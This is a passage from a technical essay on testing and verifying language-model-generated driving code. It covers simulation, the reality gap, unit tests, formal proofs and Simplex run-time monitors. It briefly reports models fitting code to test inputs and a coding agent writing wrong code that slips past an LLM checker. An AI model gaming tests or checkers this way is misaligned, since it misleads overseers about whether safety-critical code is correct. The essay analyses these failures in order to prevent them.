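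A simple simulator could cover the full 438 million kilometres. At 30 metres a second, that is 463 years of driving, but 1,000 processors, each running ten times faster than real time, would finish it in 17 days. That is practical for a final version, though the full distance would have to be driven again after each change to the code. The main obstacle for simulated driving is therefore that nobody knows how much a simulated kilometre shows about safety on real roads.

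### Making rare events common

Most driving is uneventful, so most of those kilometres would be wasted. A common reply to the distance argument is that the builder can fill the test with dangerous situations and correct for their frequency afterwards. This is called importance sampling. If a situation x has probability f(x) on the road and g(x) in the test, each crash counts with the weight f(x)/g(x), and the estimated crash rate over n runs is

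(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in a crash

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one of every 10,000 stretches of real driving, and the driving code crashes in a fifth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain no crash. If the builder makes the car ahead brake violently in half the runs, the test will contain about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is 1 in 50,000, with a standard error of about 10%. An ordinary test would need around 5.5 million runs to be as precise.

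Tests with targeted scenarios use the same logic. The builder measures the crash rate in each type of scenario, multiplies it by how often that type occurs on the road, and adds up the results.

The saving depends on information that the simulation can't supply, such as how often violent braking occurs. If it really occurs once in 1,000 stretches, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and nothing in the test would reveal the mistake.

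A more serious problem is the assumption that the code never crashes without violent braking. Each run without violent braking has a weight of about 2, so one crash among them would raise the estimate a hundredfold. Even if all 500 ordinary runs in the test finish without a crash, by the method above they only show that the crash rate in ordinary traffic is below 0.6%. The estimate of 1 in 50,000 therefore needs some independent reason, such as a proof, to believe that the code is safe whenever nobody brakes violently. The estimate also excludes any situation that the builder left out, such as a lorry losing its cargo, however often it causes deaths.

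Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing, simulation and scenario tests among the possible supplements to road driving. They warn that even with these methods, it may be impossible to establish a car's safety before the public uses it.

### Other drivers who don't follow the formula

Both the frequencies and the crash rates depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. nuPlan, a simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded human driving, normally controls the other cars with a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, as highway-env does. Two research groups have replaced this formula with neural networks trained on recorded traffic, then rerun existing driving programs unchanged.

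Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, found that this changed which program came out best. The scores below are for a set of difficult scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort:

| Driver | Formula traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and a neural network) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
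| PlanTF (neural network) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (neural network) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the recorded human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based programs lost 5 to 9 points, while four of the five neural networks in the full comparison gained. Peng and colleagues suggest that the rule-based programs had been exploiting the simple traffic. On randomly chosen scenarios, these programs lost less than 2 points, so the losses are mostly in difficult situations.

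The last row, a replay of what a human driver actually did, is a useful check on the simulator itself. In formula traffic, the replay scored lower than two of the programs, which suggests that something was wrong with the traffic. It does much better in the learned traffic, partly because only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle use the neural network. The rest repeat their recorded movements, which fit the recorded human's path.

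Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, used a different neural network for the traffic and tested 14 driving programs. Nearly all the overall scores fell, including those of neural-network programs, although many programs did better than before at lane changes and turns. They also fault the formula because a car that follows it can't see vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so it ignores a vehicle that is trying to merge until that vehicle enters its lane, then brakes too hard.

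The two studies had opposite results on whether neural drivers score better or worse in realistic traffic, so a score from either simulator partly reflects its traffic model. Both found that rule-based programs, the kind most similar to ADRD's code, score lower in hard scenarios. ADRD's driving times would probably fall too if the other cars behaved more like people. In ADRD's favour, the rule-based drivers kept up reasonable basic behaviour in Hagedorn and colleagues' most extreme scenarios, while the neural drivers failed abruptly.

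### Measurements, brakes and tyres

Small measurement errors can defeat a rule that works perfectly on exact data. Take the car-following rule with its limit of 5k(k + 1)/2 metres. At a closing speed of 15.5 metres a second, the car needs four `SLOWER` commands, so k is 4 and the limit is 50 metres. If a sensor reports 14.9 instead, k is 3 and the limit drops to 30. From a gap of 31 metres, the results are:

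| Closing speed reported | Gap at each second |
|---|---|
| 15.5 m/s (correct) | 31, 20.5, 15, 14.5 |
| 0.6 m/s too low every time | 31, 15.5, 5, contact |

highway-env supplies the exact number, so no quantity of runs there would reveal this crash. The builder would have to add errors to the inputs on purpose, with sizes taken from the sensors of the intended car.

Brakes and tyres cause similar problems. If a wet road halves a car's deceleration from 6 to 3 metres per second squared, the distance it needs to lose 20 metres per second of closing speed doubles from 33 to 67 metres. A half-second delay before the brakes respond adds another 10 metres.

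Physical experiments can show which of these differences matter most. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four ways of running the same tests on a small model car driving around obstacles on indoor tracks: entirely in a matching simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, with the real car receiving real sensor data that contained virtual objects, and with everything real. The pure simulation understated how much real runs vary. Some failures appeared in only some setups, and differences in sensing changed the car's behaviour more than differences in steering and acceleration. The setup with virtual objects in real sensor data gave results closest to those of the fully real tests.

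The ranking may not hold for a full-sized car. A model car on an indoor floor puts little demand on its tyres, but at motorway speed in the rain, tyre grip could easily matter more than the camera. Both driving systems in the experiment also processed raw sensor data, whereas code like ADRD's would receive errors indirectly, through whatever perception software fills in the table of positions and speeds.

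In a survey of people who work on driving systems, about half of the follow-up responses mentioned the concern that simulation may miss real conditions such as changing light and sensor noise (*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, 2025).

### Events that were never in the test

A simulator with perfect sensors, traffic and tyres would still contain only the events someone put into it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much this matters within CARLA, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an unfamiliar variation, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales blocking the road. Each pair therefore isolates the effect of one change, whereas COvolve's 71% success rate in an unseen town reflects the combined effect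 of every difference between two towns.

On average, seven neural driving systems succeeded 22.8% less often on the unfamiliar routes. (This is a relative drop, so going from 50 successes to 40 would be a drop of 20%.) The systems coped well with objects that didn't require any reaction, like a construction site in another lane. They did worst when they needed behaviour they had rarely or never learned, such as stopping and waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

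The most relevant result for generated code comes from PlanT 2.0, a neural network that receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of camera images. Its success rate fell from 85% to 58%, the largest relative drop of all. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a roadworks site and left only the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to go around cones rather than whatever blocks the lane. ADRD's code also gets exact information about its surroundings, but this result shows that such information doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

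A rule-based program called PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.8%, falling from 97% to 95.3%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios so they could check that the scenarios were solvable. The result shows only that a programmer who knows about a situation can write a rule for it. A rule-based program without such additions might have done as badly as the neural networks. For the same reason, the benchmark's rules forbid training on its scenarios, and ROSE-Drive's gain on Fail2Drive before revision is better evidence about unfamiliar events than its final gain.

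The problem would be harder for ADRD's code, because its table of vehicles wouldn't include hay bales or a fallen tree.

Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. I think "necessary" is a little too strong, because a car can fail in a simulator for reasons that don't exist outside it.

### Comparing the simulator with the road

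Simulator errors can mislead a builder in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when the simulator is less demanding than reality and fails to expose a fault, from false alarms, when it produces failures that wouldn't happen on the road. In a revision loop, the coder responds to a false alarm by writing a rule against a crash that only the simulator could cause, and that rule stays in the program wherever it is used.

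The review covers 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Most propose ways to reduce the differences, and 94% report some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 of the studies combine different kinds of measurement, such as the realism of the sensor data and the behaviour of the car. A more realistic camera image is of little use to a builder who doesn't know whether it changes which tests the code passes.

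Researchers usually check simulated traffic by comparing its statistics with those of recorded traffic. Peng and colleagues compared how close cars come to colliding, measured as the time left before impact if neither car changed course. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, their learned traffic differed from the recordings by only 0.015, compared with 0.062 for the traffic that follows the formula. This comparison doesn't show how people would respond if the ego vehicle did something the recorded driver didn't. *ReactSim-Bench* tests simulated traffic on 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle brakes, turns or drifts differently from the recorded car. It checks whether the reactions are safe and physically possible, but it can't compare them with what the real drivers would have done, because no such recording exists.

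The most direct check is to repeat some of the simulated scenarios with a real car on a test track, and official rules on simulator credibility include comparison with physical tests in the evidence. If the builder picks 50 scenarios at random from those the code passed in simulation, and the real car passes all 50, then by the same formula as before, up to 5.8% of the simulated passes could still be failures on the track. Running another hundred million kilometres in the simulator would not lower that figure, because it depends only on the number of track tests.

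## Checking the code with static analysis, tests and proofs

A simulator finds a fault only if some run triggers it. Engineers can also examine the program itself, and the strongest of these checks cover situations that nobody thought to simulate. The faulty car-following rule from the earlier crash, which slows the car only when the gap is below 25 metres, makes a good test case:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Does it catch the 25-metre fault? |
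|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code is grammatical, and its names and types fit together | No |
| Coding rules | The code avoids constructs that often cause errors | No |
| Unit tests | The function returns the right answer for chosen inputs | Only if somebody chose an input like a 40-metre gap closing at 20 m/s |
| Human reading | A person found the logic sensible | Perhaps |
| Formal verification | The code, or a model of it, meets the specification for every input, under stated assumptions | Yes, if the specification forbids contact |

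It makes sense to run static analysis first, then tests, then proofs. A unit test can't run code that doesn't compile, and there is little point in spending hours on a proof about code that fails an obvious test.

### Compilers and coding rules

ADRD's functions are in Python, which checks very little before a program runs. If the coder misspells a variable in the branch for a blocked middle lane, the function works until that branch first runs, then stops with an error. A C++ compiler would reject the misspelt name before the program could run.

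Compilers still accept many dangerous constructs, so car companies add coding rules, usually the MISRA guidelines for C and C++. Rule 5-0-4 of the 2008 C++ edition, for example, forbids automatic conversion of a signed integer to an unsigned one. Without this rule, a closing speed of −1 metre a second, which means the car ahead is pulling away, can become 4,294,967,295 in a 32-bit unsigned variable.

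Ordinary software finds such violations, but language models don't always repair them. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), each chatbot received code with violations, the number and text of the broken rule, and a request to fix every case. For Rule 5-0-4, ChatGPT fixed all the violations, Google Gemini fixed about half, and Meta AI identified only 4 of 21. Newer models would probably do better, but the builder should still rerun the checking software after each repair.

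### Signals that don't exist

Code for a real car has to use the manufacturer's interfaces, but a language model may invent ones that don't exist. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the simple task of switching off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program needed two signals from the Vehicle Signal Specification, a standard catalogue of names for vehicle data. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the older Codex each had one attempt and up to four repairs guided by error messages.

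Given a one-line request, all three models invented signals, and none produced a working program. When the prompt included a list of 20 real signals, the models stopped inventing them but chose a signal ending in `Wiping.System.Mode` when the task needed the one ending in `Wiping.Mode`. Both signals exist, so a check for invented names would not catch this error. One of Codex's programs ran, but the wipers stayed on. When the prompt also contained a half-finished program, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one repair and GPT-4o after two, but Codex never did. Seven smaller models produced nothing usable even with the half-finished program.

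Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems*, try to prevent such errors before any code is written. Their software searches the catalogue for signals that fit the task, lets the language model choose only from those, and can then confirm that each choice is in the catalogue. The model also writes an event chain, which lists the steps from sensor to action, and a small program checks their order and timing. In the trial, a car had to switch on its hazard lights when a camera or lidar detected a pedestrian. The rules required the camera step to come before the lights and the car to react within 90 milliseconds.

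The generated code ran on a modified Volkswagen ID. Buzz on a test bench, which is further than most such projects get. The timing check is weaker than it looks because it compares the time limit with an estimate in the event chain, not with the finished code's measured running time.

### Unit tests and the requirement behind them

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) combines several of these checks in one automatic pipeline. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model that runs on a company's own computers, writes C++ code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. Each attempt must contain the right function name, compile, satisfy an analysis tool that includes MISRA rules, and pass a set of unit tests. If an attempt fails, the model tries again.

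Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass all four checks: 2 for the function name, 2 for compilation, 4.3 for the analysis tool and 8 for the unit tests. A larger or newer model would very likely need fewer attempts, but the order of difficulty is plausible for any model because the unit tests are the first check that depends on what the code does.

The pipeline doesn't tell the model the details of failed unit tests. If it told the model that the test with a 12-metre gap at 15 metres a second had failed, the model could add a branch for exactly that input and pass without improving the rule. Withholding the details prevents this but also makes the fault harder to find, which may be partly why this stage took the most attempts. Kirchner and Knoll didn't run a version that revealed the details, so the size of either effect is unknown. In a revision loop, the builder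 can give the model full reports of development crashes to help it find faults, but only a pass or fail on the acceptance tests so that it can't write branches for their specific inputs.

Each of the three finished functions then controlled a car in CARLA as it followed another car. The lead car's behaviour varied at random, again to keep the model from fitting its code to one scenario, and the functions received distances from simulated cameras instead of exact positions. All three met their requirements, keeping about 10 metres behind the lead car, mostly between 8 and 12, and braking at less than 5 metres per second squared even in emergencies.

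The trouble is in the requirements. From the industry standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, Kirchner and Knoll derive a minimum distance of

max(c_min, τ_min · v)

where c_min is a fixed distance, τ_min a minimum time gap and v the car's speed. They also set a following distance of 10 metres, calling it "an optimal balance between safety and driving comfort". They don't give a value for τ_min, but the time gap that 10 metres leaves is easy to work out:

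| Speed | Time gap at 10 metres | Distance for a 1-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 2.0 s | 5 m |
| 36 km/h | 1.0 s | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.72 s | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.36 s | 28 m |
| 130 km/h | 0.28 s | 36 m |

A distance of 10 metres satisfies the formula only at speeds up to 10/τ_min metres per second. If τ_min is 1 second, the two requirements contradict each other above 36 kilometres an hour.

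The braking limit makes the short distance worse. If both cars are travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and the one ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 64.3 metres. The car behind, braking at 5, needs 77.2 metres even if it reacts instantly, so a 10-metre gap is 2.9 metres too short. Unit tests and simulations would not detect this if the expected answer in each test is 10 metres, and a function that sensibly kept 28 metres at this speed would fail them.

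### Reading a tree of 65 nodes

A person reading the code can ask whether 10 metres is enough, which no compiler or unit test can do. Zeng and colleagues count this as a main advantage of generated rules over neural networks, and argue that experts can read ADRD's decision trees and spot logical weaknesses. They don't test this with readers, but they do report the size of three trees, all written for an aggressive driving style on four lanes:

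| Traffic density | Nodes | Branches | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 34 |

Between the last two rows, the tree gained only four nodes but became almost three times as deep. More than half of its nodes must therefore lie on a single path, so the program is more like a long list of conditions than a spreading tree. A condition near the end of such a list applies only if every earlier one was false. With 34 conditions, a careful reader has to check 561 pairs to see what happens when both conditions in a pair are true and the code acts on the first. The traffic was also lighter than in ADRD's driving tests, which started at a density of 2.0.

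A tree always has one branch fewer than it has nodes, but only the counts in the middle row fit this rule. In the other two rows, some branches presumably rejoin, or the counts are wrong.

The tree that Zeng and colleagues present as easy to read omits some of the numbers to make its structure clearer. A reviewer needs the numbers at least as much as the diagram, because the fault in the car-following crash was the number 25, not the structure.

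Builders can make the tree easier to review by choosing a conservative driving style. Zeng and colleagues found that this style produced a shallower and simpler tree than an aggressive one in the same traffic. Builders can also give the reviewer a table of every threshold with its unit and the tactic it comes from, and have software check the 561 pairs.

### A proof of the car-following rule

The repaired car-following rule is simple enough to prove correct by hand in its simplified model. The model assumes one decision a second, immediate speed changes of 5 metres a second, and a car ahead moving at a steady speed. Let g be the gap in metres and, as before, 5k the closing speed in metres a second. The rule allows `IDLE` only if g is more than 5k(k + 1)/2, and otherwise returns `SLOWER`.

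If the car starts slowing now, it still gains 5(k − 1) + 5(k − 2) + … + 0 metres on the car ahead, which adds up to 5k(k − 1)/2. It can therefore avoid a crash as long as

g > 5k(k − 1)/2

The proof works by induction. It shows that if this condition holds at one decision, it also holds at the next, whichever command the rule returns.

**`IDLE`.** The closing speed stays the same and the gap shrinks by 5k. Since the rule returned `IDLE`, g was more than 5k(k + 1)/2, so the new gap is more than

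5k(k + 1)/2 − 5k = 5k(k − 1)/2

which is the condition again. If k is 0, the gap doesn't shrink and nothing changes.

**`SLOWER`.** The closing speed drops by one step, so k becomes k − 1, and the gap shrinks by 5(k − 1). Before the command, g was more than 5k(k − 1)/2, so the new gap is more than

5k(k − 1)/2 − 5(k − 1) = 5(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

which is the condition with k − 1 in place of k.

So if the condition holds at the start, it holds at every later decision. The condition also keeps the gap above zero, because 5k(k − 1)/2 is never negative. The cars can't touch between decisions, because the gap changes at a constant rate during each second and is positive at the start and end of that second. The proof also covers closing speeds that aren't multiples of 5, because the code rounds k up, so the real gap shrinks by no more than the amount used in the proof.

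In the original crash, the car started 40 metres back with k = 4. The condition requires more than 30 metres, so the crash was avoidable. The old rule returned `IDLE`, which left a gap of 20 metres and broke the condition. An attempt to prove that the old rule preserves the condition fails at this decision, without simulating the crash.

The proof covers one rule, but a driving function may have dozens of branches that return a different command before reaching that rule. A proof of the whole function needs a requirement for each command. `FASTER`, for example, adds a step to the closing speed, so by the same reasoning it is allowed only if g is more than 5(k + 1)(k + 2)/2, or 75 metres when k is 4. A lane change must meet the condition for the car ahead in the new lane and a separate requirement for the car behind.

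The proof also depends on its assumptions, which are easy to break:

| Assumption | An example that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The car ahead never brakes | Both cars travel at 40 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the one ahead brakes at 6 m/s². They touch in the third second. |
| Commands take effect at once | With a one-second delay, a car 45 metres back and closing at 20 m/s has gaps of 45, 25 and 10 metres, then contact. |
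| `SLOWER` always reduces speed | At ADRD's lowest speed of 20 m/s, the command does nothing, so the car runs into one doing 12 m/s. |
| The condition holds at the start | A car pulls in 20 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 m/s, where the condition requires more than 30. |
| The inputs are exact | The sensor reports too low a closing speed, and the rule waits too long. |

An engineer can add most of these to the model and prove a more cautious rule. If the car ahead may brake, the engineer assumes a limit on how hard it can brake and requires enough distance to avoid a collision in that case. To cover gradual braking, the model must also include what happens between decisions. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a model of this kind, which includes continuous motion, for part of the open-source driving system Autoware.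 It mentions an earlier proof for adaptive cruise control, but notes that few projects have formally verified the actual controller code of a practical driving system.

### Counterexamples from a solver and from a simulator

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true at once. The engineer uses it to search for a gap and a closing speed at which the condition holds now but fails a second later under the command the code returns. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the code is proved correct for the model. Any values it finds are a counterexample to the proof.

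Counterexample-guided synthesis writes programs by pairing a learner with a verifier. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a learner that guesses a solution and a verifier that checks it over the whole domain. If the check fails, the learner receives the counterexample and guesses again.

For example, the closing speed might be 20 metres a second, and the program might slow the car whenever the gap is at or below a single threshold. The learner guesses a threshold of 25 metres, and the solver returns a gap of 40 as a counterexample. The learner raises the threshold to 40, and the solver returns 45. The learner raises it to 45, and the solver returns 50. At 50, the solver proves that no counterexample exists, and the process ends. If the solver had returned 50 the first time, one repair would have been enough. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis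 via Inductive Learning* (2015) studies this effect in general, comparing how much a learner can achieve with different kinds of counterexample.

The revision loop is almost the same, with the coder as the learner, the simulator as the verifier, and a collision report as a counterexample. But when the simulator stops finding counterexamples, some may remain that no run reached, whereas a solver stops finding them only when none exist.

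Suppose the threshold has risen to 49 metres. The rule now fails only if the car has between 49 and 50 metres left at one of its decisions. The gap shrinks by 20 metres a second, so this happens for about one in 20 starting gaps. Twenty random runs have a 36% chance of all missing the fault, in which case the builder would accept the code, whereas a solver would find the fault every time.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured what happens after such a miss. Language models wrote code to predict how a simulated cart moves, and a test accepted the code if it reproduced a sample of recorded movements. The track had a wall that random movements seldom reached. Whenever the sample contained no contact with the wall, the accepted code omitted the wall, and a planner that relied on the code drove the cart into the wall and kept it there. Only about 2% of the planner's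 queries fell in the part of the track where the test was provably informative. A good controller may likewise spend its time in situations that random tests rarely reach.

Finding the counterexample doesn't guarantee a repair either. When the sample did include contacts with a simple barrier such as the wall, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, the models recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts and most often wrote a threshold on one variable instead. Safe following also depends on two variables, the gap and the closing speed, but "slow below 41 metres" uses only the gap. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to check that a revised rule uses all the variables it should.

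A conventional synthesis program treats each counterexample as a constraint that all later guesses must satisfy. A language model only receives the counterexample as text, and its later code may fail on the same case, so the builder still needs the regression set.

Some systems fall between the two. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) has a language model write programs that guide a planner, then checks whether each program satisfies an exact mathematical property. The check stops at the first violation and returns it, which is more useful than a score. But it covers only a training set of tasks, so passing doesn't prove that the property holds on other tasks.

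### Putting proof tools in the loop

A builder can keep the revision loop and use real verifiers for the final decision. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote Java controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The controllers were 221 to 618 lines long and had to meet between 23 and 81 requirements. Software extracted formal models from the Java and passed them to three proof tools:

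- Dafny checks each change of operating mode against a contract, such as which mode must follow when an obstacle is close.
- FDR4 searches for states in which the controller gets stuck or loops internally for ever.
- Isabelle proves that certain conditions on the controller's data always hold, and that every mode has some operation available.

The system turned each failed proof into an instruction for the next attempt. In all 15 runs, five for each robot, the code passed every proof within two or three attempts. None of the 30 single attempts without feedback passed every proof.

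The second figure overstates how bad the first drafts were, because 20 of the failures don't necessarily involve unsafe behaviour. None of the ten programs for the chemical robot compiled, so they never reached a proof tool. All ten for the ground robot used the name "clock", which clashed with a reserved word.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the proofs are useful. Claude again had several attempts, but it received only compilation and extraction errors, and the run stopped once those were fixed. All 15 finished programs failed the checks of at least one proof tool. Only Dafny found a fault in six of them, and only Isabelle in two, so both tools were needed to catch every faulty program. These runs stopped after one or two attempts, fewer than in the full loop, and a few more attempts might have removed some faults by chance. Still, the results show that code can compile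 and have the right structure without meeting its specification.

Wei and colleagues also found that a proof can succeed without showing anything about the code. In an early version, some of the statements to prove were just "true", which any tool accepts at once, so the first drafts would have counted as verified. They rewrote the statements and added an automatic check for trivial ones.

The method doesn't support models that combine switching between modes with continuous motion. It can prove that a controller enters its braking mode when the gap is short, but not that the car then stops in time.

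### Proofs about motion

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) does deal with motion. A language model proposes a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is at least zero at the start, is negative in every unsafe state, and cannot drop below zero as the system moves. The car-following proof uses the same idea, with the function g − 5k(k − 1)/2. For systems with a controller, the model also proposes the control formula.

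LLM2Cert first tests each proposal on sample states, which quickly eliminates bad ones. Cao and colleagues write that passing this step "provides no guarantee". SMT solvers then attempt the proof. Anything they can't settle goes to a second language-model agent, which writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program checks step by step. In one example, the solvers settled three of four statements. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time after 30 seconds. The agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

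LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems. Without feedback, it would have verified 63 from its first proposals, a figure Cao and colleagues reconstructed from the successful runs. With feedback, it verified 57 using only the solvers and 60 using only Lean, so having both kinds of proof tool mattered at least as much as the feedback. The whole run took two and a half hours, so time is hardly an obstacle. The 24 systems without a proof may still be safe, since the search may just have failed.

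The agent that writes the Lean proofs can't change the statement it has to prove, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions. This makes it safe to give the agent detailed feedback. Unit-test details can help a model fit its code to a few inputs, but a proof has to work for every input, so the agent can't gain by memorising some of them. In a test on 26 failed proofs, reporting only that a proof had failed led to 1 repair, while the compiler's full messages led to 17 and organised messages led to 21.

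### When the checker is another language model

In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate the problem and a conventional program, Dionysos, to compute the controller. A person describes a space in words, with its obstacles, a starting point and a target, and GPT-4o turns the description into a few lines of numbers. Dionysos then divides the possible positions and headings into small cells, works out every cell the vehicle could reach from each one, and selects commands that take the vehicle to the target without hitting an obstacle. The resulting controller is correct by construction for the vehicle model and the obstacles in the input.

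If a number in the input to Dionysos is wrong, the resulting controller is correct for a different space from the one described. A second GPT-4o agent therefore checks the numbers against the description and sends mistakes back. On 60 descriptions of 20 spaces, asking the model to plan the route directly gave 7 correct results. Having it translate the description for Dionysos gave 34, and adding the checker raised this to 39. The checker also blocked most of the remaining wrong translations.

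Bayat and colleagues limited this exchange to two rounds. In longer exchanges, the first agent sometimes produced incorrect code that looked valid enough to pass the checker. They don't report how often, but it probably happened because the checker's objections reveal what it looks for, and the agent can satisfy them without correcting the numbers. An SMT solver doesn't have this weakness, because it accepts code only if the mathematics is correct.

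### What each proof covers and who checks the specification

| Proof | What it covers | What it leaves open | Who provides the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following rule | No contact, in a model with one-second decisions | Braking ahead, delay, sensor error and the rest of the function | The engineer who writes the condition |
| Wei and colleagues | Switching between modes, in models extracted from the Java | Motion, and whether the extracted model behaves exactly like the Java | The researchers, who wrote the requirements |
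| Cao and colleagues | Safety or stability of stated equations with a stated control formula | Whether a real vehicle follows the equations, and whether its software matches the formula | The benchmark, which fixes the equations and the unsafe states |
| Bayat and colleagues | Reaching the target without hitting the listed obstacles | Whether the list matches the real space | A language model, checked by another |

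None of these tools can check whether the specification itself is right. A proof that a car stays exactly 10 metres behind the next one would be valid even though 10 metres is too close on a motorway.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this step, though for software that decides who may access which files. It splits the written requirements into small formal statements, each linked to the sentence it comes from. A person or a language model approves the statements one by one. A model writes the program only after this approval, and it can't alter the approved statements.

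In one example, a musician shares an album with "band members". If the specification records only that a user is a band member, members of any band can download the album, and no later proof will reveal the mistake. The finished program behaved exactly like an independently written one on 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the program directly. In driving code, "the car ahead" is ambiguous in a similar way to "band members", since it may or may not include a vehicle halfway into the lane.

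*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) generates the specification and the C program together, because when they are written separately they often don't fit each other and the proof fails. However, if one model writes both, it can put the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof will then succeed despite the error. For driving code, a person should approve the specification before the coder starts.

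That person can test the specification on examples, as engineers test code. The specification should rule out every crash in the regression set that the car could have avoided, and allow recordings of ordinary careful driving. It also helps to look for the worst behaviour the specification would accept. For example, "The cars never touch" accepts the 1-metre following distance that the repaired rule can produce.

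## Run-time monitors and fallback controllers

Proving a whole driving function, rather than one rule, takes a lot of work, and the engineer would have to repeat much of it after every revision. The engineer can instead leave the function unproved and have a monitor check each command while the car drives. If a command could lead to a crash, a simpler controller takes over. Only the monitor and the simpler controller then need a proof, and neither changes when the coder rewrites the function.

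### The Simplex design

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It has four elements:

- an untrusted controller, which here is the generated driving code;
- a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the vehicle's state or commands;
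- a switching condition, the formula that the monitor evaluates;
- a fallback controller, which drives when the monitor rejects a command.

The fallback controller can be much less capable than the driving code. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two don't need the same functionality. The fallback doesn't have to overtake or find the right exit, as long as it keeps the car safe.

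The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. If the monitor waits until the next state would be a crash, a moving car may be unable to stop in time. In the earlier car-following crash, the gap was 40 metres and closing at 20 metres a second. Suppose a monitor checks once a second and the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The monitor would allow `IDLE`, because a second later the gap would still be 20 metres. But the fallback would then need 33 metres to match the other car's speed, so it could no longer prevent the collision.

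The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still cope after the command has run. For a command that keeps the current speed, the condition is

g − cT > c² / (2b)

where g is the gap, c the closing speed, T the time between checks and b the fallback's braking. In the example, the gap must exceed 53 metres. If the monitor checked ten times a second, 35 metres would be enough, so a faster monitor can leave the driving code in control for longer.

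### A fallback that nobody has proved safe

In the original design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over. This is difficult for anything with complicated motion. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check of one concrete plan at every step:

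1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposal and ends somewhere safe.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, and would stay safe if its last command were repeated for ever, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command.
4. Otherwise, the monitor throws the new plan away and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

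In the driving example, a plan might hold speed for one second and then brake at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match. From a gap of 60 metres, this leaves the car about 7 metres behind the car ahead, so the monitor accepts it. A second later the gap is 40 metres, and a new plan that holds speed for another second before braking would end in a crash. The monitor rejects it, and the car follows the rest of the old plan, braking immediately and still ending about 7 metres behind.

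The safety proof is by induction, like the one for the car-following rule. The car starts with a safe plan, and the monitor only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. The car therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on, even if both controllers are wrong or late.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the untrusted controller always stays in control if two conditions hold. Every command it proposes must leave a safe course of action available, and the fallback controller and monitor must always find it.

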